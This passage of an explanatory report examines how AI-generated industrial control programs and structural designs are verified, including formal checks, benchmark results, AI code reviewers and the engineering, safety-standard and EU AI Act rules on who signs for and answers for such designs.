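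```
if transmitter_failed then setpoint := 2500
if low_flow then setpoint := 500
```

A formal check of this program would have four steps:

1. An engineer writes the requirement as precise rules. The first rule is that the setpoint is 2500 whenever the transmitter has failed. The second is that it is 500 whenever the flow is low and the transmitter has not failed.
2. A translator turns the program into a mathematical model. The controller runs its program over and over, and on each run it reads the sensors, calculates and sets the outputs. The model describes how one run changes every value.
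3. A model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a rule.
4. If it finds one, it reports it as a counterexample, and a programmer or an AI system repairs the program and repeats the check. If none exists, the rule is proved for the model.

| Transmitter failed | Low flow | Program's setpoint | Required setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal value | Normal value |
| No | Yes | 500 | 500 |
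| Yes | No | 2500 | 2500 |
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 2500 |

The last row is the counterexample. The second line of the program overwrites the first, and swapping the two lines fixes the fault. Tests that tried each condition separately would have passed the faulty program. Tu and colleagues found the fault by analysing the source code.

An engineer can check every case by hand when a program has only two inputs, but 40 on/off inputs have about a trillion combinations, and most control programs also store values from earlier runs. Model checkers handle this by analyzing large groups of cases at once. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes PLCverif as the best-developed open-source tool for this job and says that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed it and has used it in production since 2019.

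Tu and colleagues' system, SemaPLC, gives a language model access to the existing project and requires it to run and test its program. The robot maker KUKA uses SemaPLC, which cut development time by an average of 45%, according to reports from internal projects. On 117 small programming tasks, averaged over seven language models, 72.6% of its programs passed a formal check, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC. But a program can pass while breaking up to one in five of its rules, which no plant owner could accept for safety rules.

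Formal tools can't yet check everything, either. For programs that used timers, the check was inconclusive on all 174 rules. Tu and colleagues count these cases as failures, although the programs may be correct. Timers are common in industrial control. A burner controller, for instance, has to blow air through the furnace for a set time before lighting it. A proof also applies only to the program the tool analysed, and *ESBMC-Arduino* is about the difference between that program and what runs on the device.

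### Reading the specification instead of the program

When a program has been proved to follow a set of rules, the engineer reads the rules instead of the program, but the rules can be wrong too. If the refinery engineer had reversed the priority and written that low flow always means 500, the model checker would have proved the faulty program correct and rejected the repaired one. Two rules are quicker to read than a long program, but the capture-the-flag experiment showed that people often misjudge what formal rules allow.

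Mistakes in specifications are common even in published research. Tu and colleagues used 117 tasks from Agents4PLC's benchmark. Engineers audited them and found that 43 tasks had defects in their criteria for judging programs. Further review found wrong constants, contradictions, and rules that were true whatever the program did. Tu and colleagues revised 53 tasks in total.

When an AI system writes both the program and the rules for checking it, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written control programs in a simulated plant. In one task, a machine had to pass a workpiece to a receiver, whose sensor could confirm the transfer only after the machine let go. Agents4PLC wrote a program that waited for the confirmation before letting go, and rules that required the same order. The program passed every check and never released the workpiece.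 As in the steel-mill audit, the rules did not catch a lack of progress, but here they also required the behaviour that caused it.

Formal checks also didn't make up for a poor understanding of the plant in the rest of the study. GPT-5.5 alone completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues tested four systems that add checking to GPT-5.5 and found no consistent improvement. In the hard material-handling cases, GPT-5.5 alone completed 29%, while two of those systems, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC, completed 16% and 10%.

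That seems to contradict Tu and colleagues' finding that their system helped every model they tried. But the two studies measured different things, and a program can satisfy rules about its own outputs and still fail to move a workpiece. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt the four systems to their simulator and limit the systems' computing budgets. Such comparisons can be difficult to make. *AutoPLC* (2024), which describes a rival system, reports that the Agents4PLC results couldn't be reproduced because the necessary details had not been released.

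Nobody has compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, but the simulator still exposed a misunderstanding that had carried over into the formal check. A firm can reduce the risk of such carryover by having someone other than the program's author write the rules from the customer's requirements. PLCverif should make this easier because it includes patterns designed for engineers to state requirements.

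### Three layers of checks on a structure

The structural design system of Luo and colleagues uses three layers of checks. Each looks for errors in a different place.

The first layer tests the analysis program on ten standard cases. The program's results must be within 1% of a textbook formula, or within 2% to 3% of a separate model where no simple formula exists. The program passed all ten.

The second layer checks the model of the particular structure. Software confirms that the model has connected parts, supports and loads. It then draws the structure for the user to confirm the dimensions and loads before the analysis starts. These checks are meant to catch misunderstandings, such as a language model treating a beam's total length as a single span.

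The third layer compares the results with the building code. For example, a beam supported at each end may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, or 36 mm over 9 metres. The language model gets the results as feedback and has up to ten attempts to correct the design.

The feedback helped most with the harder structures, raising compliance from zero to 100% for trusses and from zero to 93.3% for frames. Using more agents without the feedback made no difference. About six of the 440 runs still did not comply, all for frames that needed a different arrangement of members. The system can only change sizes and materials, so it marked these designs as failed and left them to the engineer.

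We can learn little about the human part of the process from the system's overall compliance rate of 98.6%, because Luo and colleagues scripted the user's confirmations to make the experiment repeatable. Nobody measured how often a real user would notice a wrong span in the drawing. The same code check guided the repairs and decided whether the design complied, so a design could break a requirement missing from that check and still count as compliant.

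The final designs used about 6% less material, and the average of their lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That is still a large margin, but spare strength can protect a building against a load that everyone forgot. An engineer approving a leaner design therefore has more reason to ask whether the list of loads is complete.

### What still needs a person

Machines are already better than people at repetitive checks, such as comparing every beam with every clause of a building code or trying every combination of inputs. AI reviewers are also good at finding faults that are visible in the text. In CRBugBench, their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when it was not.

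AI reviewers have more trouble working out what is wrong than finding where it is. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents seldom ran the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. AI-generated designs usually come with a fluent description, so a reviewer that trusts descriptions is a poor safeguard against errors in them.

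Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. So people may not be better at finding dangerous mistakes in a program, but they can know things that aren't in the files. For example, an AI reviewer can confirm that a boiler controller closes the fuel valve when the pressure sensor reads too high, but it can't account for the maintenance crew disconnecting that sensor every month unless somebody wrote this down. An engineer who has visited the plant might ask whether the sensor is ever disconnected.

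Somebody also has to decide whether the requirement is right. A proof can show that a reservoir controller never lets the water fall below a certain level, but not whether that level leaves enough for the town in a drought.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't read everything AI produces and should instead inspect the evidence for it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. For a large control program, an engineer might read the specification, the assumptions behind the proofs, the list of tested situations and the AI reviewer's objections. This is a sensible use of limited time, but much of the evidence may come from the system that made the design, and a summary can leave out the important part. The paper also proposes treating released code as provisional and having AI monitor it in use. That approach suits traffic light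 software better than building foundations, which are much harder to change after release.

### Evidence for removing the person

Yang and colleagues think current evidence supports lights-off operation only for small changes with minor consequences. A firm can estimate how much more evidence it would need to use lights-off operation for designs with more serious consequences.

Suppose the expected loss from faults that survive testing is €500,000, as in the worked example, and an engineer's review costs €20,000 on top of the AI's. The engineer's review is worth paying for if the faults that only the engineer catches make up more than 4% of those surviving faults. To test this, the firm could plant faults in its own designs and have the engineer and the AI review them separately. If the engineer finds nothing that the AI missed among 75 planted faults, the 95% upper bound on the share that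 only the engineer would catch is 3/75, or 4%. If the engineer finds one such fault, the firm would need about 120 planted faults to reach the same bound. If the expected loss is below €20,000, the engineer's review costs more than it could save.

The planted faults should include wrong requirements and missing facts about the site as well as mistakes in the code, because an AI reviewer may do well on one kind and badly on another. The firm would also have to repeat the test when it changes models. In CRBugBench, some newer models found more bugs overall but missed some that an older model had caught.

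A firm can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, so it could also test the AI reviewer on designs that failed in service. It would give the reviewer the documents that existed before the failure and see whether the reviewer raises the problem.

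## Who answers for an AI-generated design

An AI reviewer may eventually catch every fault that an engineer would. Even then, a firm might want an engineer to sign the design, because when a bridge falls the public expects someone to answer for it. That expectation leads to a second argument for readable designs, which doesn't depend on how many faults reviewers find:

1. Someone has to answer for an infrastructure design.
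2. A person can fairly answer only for what they could have examined.
3. The design must therefore be inspectable.

### Testing the argument

Answering for an AI-generated design can mean paying for the damage it causes, losing a licence or explaining why it seemed safe. An insurer can pay for the damage without seeing the design, but only someone who understood the grounds for approving it can explain why it seemed safe.

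The second premise is too strong. Engineers regularly sign for things they could not have examined. A structural engineer relies on a steel mill's test certificates and on analysis software whose code the vendor keeps secret. If the steel turns out to be weak, a fair investigator asks whether the engineer had good reason to trust the certificate. A more defensible premise is that a person can fairly answer for a decision if they had access to adequate evidence and could have refused.

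An engineer who approves an AI-generated design needs enough evidence to justify the approval, and reading the design is only one way to get it. Test results may be enough for a neural controller that trims a boiler's fuel use, if an independent relief valve protects the boiler. But when a simulator only partly covers a one-off substation protection scheme, the engineer may have little evidence besides the design itself.

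Being able to read a design also helps after a failure. Suppose a city runs the same controller at 40 pumping stations and one floods. If the controller is a readable program, engineers can trace the fault, as Siboni and colleagues did with the steel-mill stall, and work out whether it threatens the other 39. The city gets this benefit even if the original reviewer missed the fault, so the catch rate *r* in the break-even rule doesn't include it.

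### What a signature requires

In the United States, an engineer licensed by a state board may normally seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of it. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), cites a model law for the states that defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of the work. NSPE adds that the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count.

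California's *Business and Professions Code section 6703* defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work. By that definition, an engineer who receives a design selected by an automated search, reads every line and finds nothing wrong has still not done enough to seal it. They would probably also need to have set the requirements, examined the evaluator and had the power to redirect the search. The section also states that responsible charge does not refer to financial liability, so being in charge doesn't settle who pays for a failure.

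NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in its case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired used AI tools to draft a report on a contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

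The board decided that drafting the plans with AI was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output. It held that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compared using the tool to supervising an engineering intern, where the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the recommendations and accepts a result only after understanding it. The board also faulted the report because the engineer had given the client's confidential information to the AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations.

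The ruling is an ethics opinion, not law, and the case was easy because even the client could see the errors. The board did not say how much review would have been enough for a subtler fault. The comparison with an intern also has limits. An intern can usually explain how they arrived at a dimension, but a language model's explanation may not match how it arrived at one. A model can also produce 50 alternative designs in a morning, which an intern cannot.

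### What engineering bodies say about AI output

Engineering bodies broadly agree that the engineer remains responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says this is because nobody can hold an AI system accountable, and adds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The bodies differ more on what the engineer must be able to do with the AI's output.

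Texas has one of the less demanding positions. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers must check that its output is complete and accurate, and the board saw no need for new rules.

North Carolina has a much stricter standard. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to fully understand the AI's results and be able to reproduce them without any AI program. Taken literally, this would rule out a neural policy, and perhaps also a readable design that only a long automated search could have found. On a milder reading, the engineer must be able to redo the calculations that justify the design, for example by working out the forces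 in an AI-proposed truss with ordinary software. The guidelines don't specify which reading is correct.

PEGNL, the engineering regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, addresses AI tools that nobody can inspect in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). It tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails and document the results. PEGNL accepts that full verification may be impractical for most tools based on language models. In that case, engineers must oversee the work more closely and treat each output as needing independent review before anyone relies on it. A good benchmark record can therefore help justify the choice of tool, but it doesn't excuse the engineer from checking the design. PEGNL also warns that engineers cannot blame the software in disciplinary proceedings.

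This approach works well when a tool that can't be inspected produces a design that can, such as a foundation calculation. It is less clear what an independent review would involve if the design is itself a neural network. PEGNL lets engineers verify outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment", so an engineer might rely on separate tests or a proof. The engineer would have to defend that choice if someone complained.

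In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers advises that language models cannot currently serve as independent checkers. It says a competent, professionally qualified engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for its correctness. For the more demanding categories of check on roads and bridges, the checker should also avoid the designer's language model and any tool built on the same underlying model, because the checker could then miss the same faults as the designer. This advice concerned the models of 2025, which the institution considered short of experience and judgement. Better models may weaken that objection, but the risk of using the same model for design and checking would remain.

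Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering*. The profession has not resolved whether a firm that uses AI for design meets this requirement, a legal question that British engineers may also face. The paper suggests having a senior engineer review any design the AI produces.

### What safety standards require of tools

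IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial plants mentioned earlier, covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It would apply to a program that shuts off a burner when the pressure gets too high, but not to a concrete beam. Its 2010 edition divides the software tools used during development into three classes by what an error in the tool could do. The standard doesn't discuss language models as development tools, so the AI examples in the table are interpretations.

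| Class | Possible effect of an error in the tool | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the finished program | Text editor | Assistant that summarises meetings |
| T2 | A fault goes unnoticed | Test-coverage tool | AI code reviewer |
| T3 | A fault enters the program | Compiler | Language model that writes control code |

Developers who use a T3 tool need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. They can combine tests of the tool with a history of successful use in similar applications. Testers can check a compiler against its documentation, which defines what each instruction should do. No document defines the correct program for every request that an engineer might type into a language model. A benchmark score of 98% shows that the model usually succeeds on the benchmark's tasks, but not that it conforms to a specification. The evidence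 also has to cover each new version of the tool, and AI companies release new models every few months.

Where developers lack such evidence, IEC 61508 requires effective measures to control the failures the tool could cause. For AI-written code, the obvious measure is to verify it as thoroughly as human-written code. The standard's recommended techniques include design reviews, formal inspections, testing and proof. It doesn't require a person to read every line, and a developer can justify other combinations of techniques. A neural policy is much harder to justify, because several of the techniques assume a program whose structure people can analyse.

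IEC 61508 also lets developers reuse an existing component that is "proven in use", but only if they have documented experience of the same version operating in similar conditions. A new design has no such operating history, and simulated benchmark cases don't count as one. So under the standard, a good benchmark record can't replace verification of the design, although that verification includes tests of the particular design.

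DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to qualify a tool, meaning demonstrate that they can rely on it, if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Developers could therefore use a language model to write flight software without qualifying the model, as long as they carried out every required check on the code, including tracing it to its requirements.

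If the company wanted to skip those checks because the model had an excellent record, it would have to qualify the model. For software whose failure could cause a crash, a code-writing tool would need the highest of five qualification levels, which requires developing the tool about as rigorously as the flight software. A language model's developer would struggle to do this, because nobody can trace the model's billions of weights to requirements. The practical advantage of readable code is that the company can check it instead of qualifying the model.

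### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

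Article 14 applies to a design tool only if the tool counts as high-risk. For infrastructure, the main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A neural policy that disconnects power lines to protect a grid would probably qualify. A language model that drafts a pumping station's controller is not a component of the station and doesn't help run it, so on an ordinary reading Article 14 doesn't apply to the model, even if a fault in the controller could flood a town.

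The finished controller may also fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a fixed program of a few hundred control rules probably doesn't do that. Article 14 could therefore apply if a water company installs a neural policy to perform a safety function, but not if it installs a readable program that an AI wrote for the same job. The company would still have to comply with other safety laws.

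The Act also has a product route, for AI that acts as a safety component of products such as lifts. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and, among other changes, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that, under the provisional agreement, AI that only assists users or optimises performance would not automatically count. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment also moves machinery towards rules for its own sector, to avoid overlapping requirements.

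As of December 2026, none of the high-risk obligations, including Article 14, applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Annex III obligations were originally due in August 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

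### Blame without control

A rule that a person must sign every design can also do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisations behind it by putting the blame on the nearest person.

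One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but the control room's designers had helped cause it.

A design reviewer has more time than those operators had, but can end up in a similar position. A team inspecting a 5,000-line controller at the rates Fagan recommended would need more than a week. If a firm gives one engineer an afternoon to approve it, the public can learn very little about the controller from the engineer's signature, though the signature identifies someone to blame. Professional rules can make this worse when they hold the engineer fully responsible without requiring the employer to provide enough time.

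Adequate review time is the most direct remedy. A firm could set a minimum number of hours for each kind of design and record the hours reviewers spend. Investigators could also use these records. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests asking whether AI was the right tool for the work, and whether the engineer used it properly and with appropriate oversight, and accepted full responsibility. Also asking how long the engineer had for the review would help investigators tell carelessness from an impossible workload.

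Reviewers also need the power to reject a design. North Carolina's guidelines say that an engineer in responsible charge should have the authority to change or reject the work, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require companies to give the overseers of high-risk systems the necessary authority and support. Formal authority is not much use to an engineer who expects to lose a promotion for delaying a project. A firm could protect its reviewers by sending disputed designs to someone outside the project team, and could check whether reviewers ever reject designs.

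The Florida bridge shows why blame may need to be shared. The designer made the errors, but the reviewing firm could have refused to certify the bridge, so it was not simply taking the blame for errors it couldn't control. The NTSB identified failings at both firms, which is more useful to the next project than blaming only one.

### Accountability without a human reader

The firm could instead answer for the design whether or not anyone has read it. It chooses the tools, sets the reviewers' workload and keeps the profits. If it had to pay for every dangerous failure, it would have a financial reason to choose whichever check works best, even an AI reviewer with no engineer involved. Some professional rules already place duties on firms. PEGNL requires engineering companies to have internal policies for AI use, and since March 2026 a binding standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered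 Surveyors has required regulated firms to keep risk registers and document their due diligence, as the law firm Beale & Co reports.

Relying on firms alone is risky because a disaster can cost more than a firm and its insurer can pay. If a collapse costs €500 million and the firm can pay only €20 million, the firm has too little financial reason to prevent it. A fault in a foundation may also appear 40 years later, when the firm no longer exists. An engineer can't pay €500 million either, but the risk of losing their licence gives them a personal reason to object before anyone builds the design.

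The maker of the AI tool could also be held responsible. It can learn about failures from thousands of customers and correct a fault for all of them, which no single engineering firm can do. NSPE argues that people who develop or deploy AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent.

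Anyone suing the maker of an AI design tool would have to show that the tool was defective, which could be difficult. If 98.6% of a tool's designs comply with the building code, and its maker tells engineers in the documentation to check each one, a court might decide that the tool performed as promised and that the engineer should have caught the error. The maker also can't know that the ground at a particular site is softer than the survey suggested. In Britain, HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* takes the view that professionals remain responsible for work that reaches the client, whatever tools they used.

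Firms, tool makers and engineers could also answer for different parts of the same design. For a boiler with a neural controller, an engineer could sign for the relief valve, the upper limit on the fuel valve and the choice of tests, all of which a person can examine. The firm and the tool maker could agree in their contract how to share the cost of anything the network does within those limits. But licensing boards may not accept an engineer's signature on those terms. In North Carolina, for instance, the licensee remains fully responsible for all the work, including the part the AI did.
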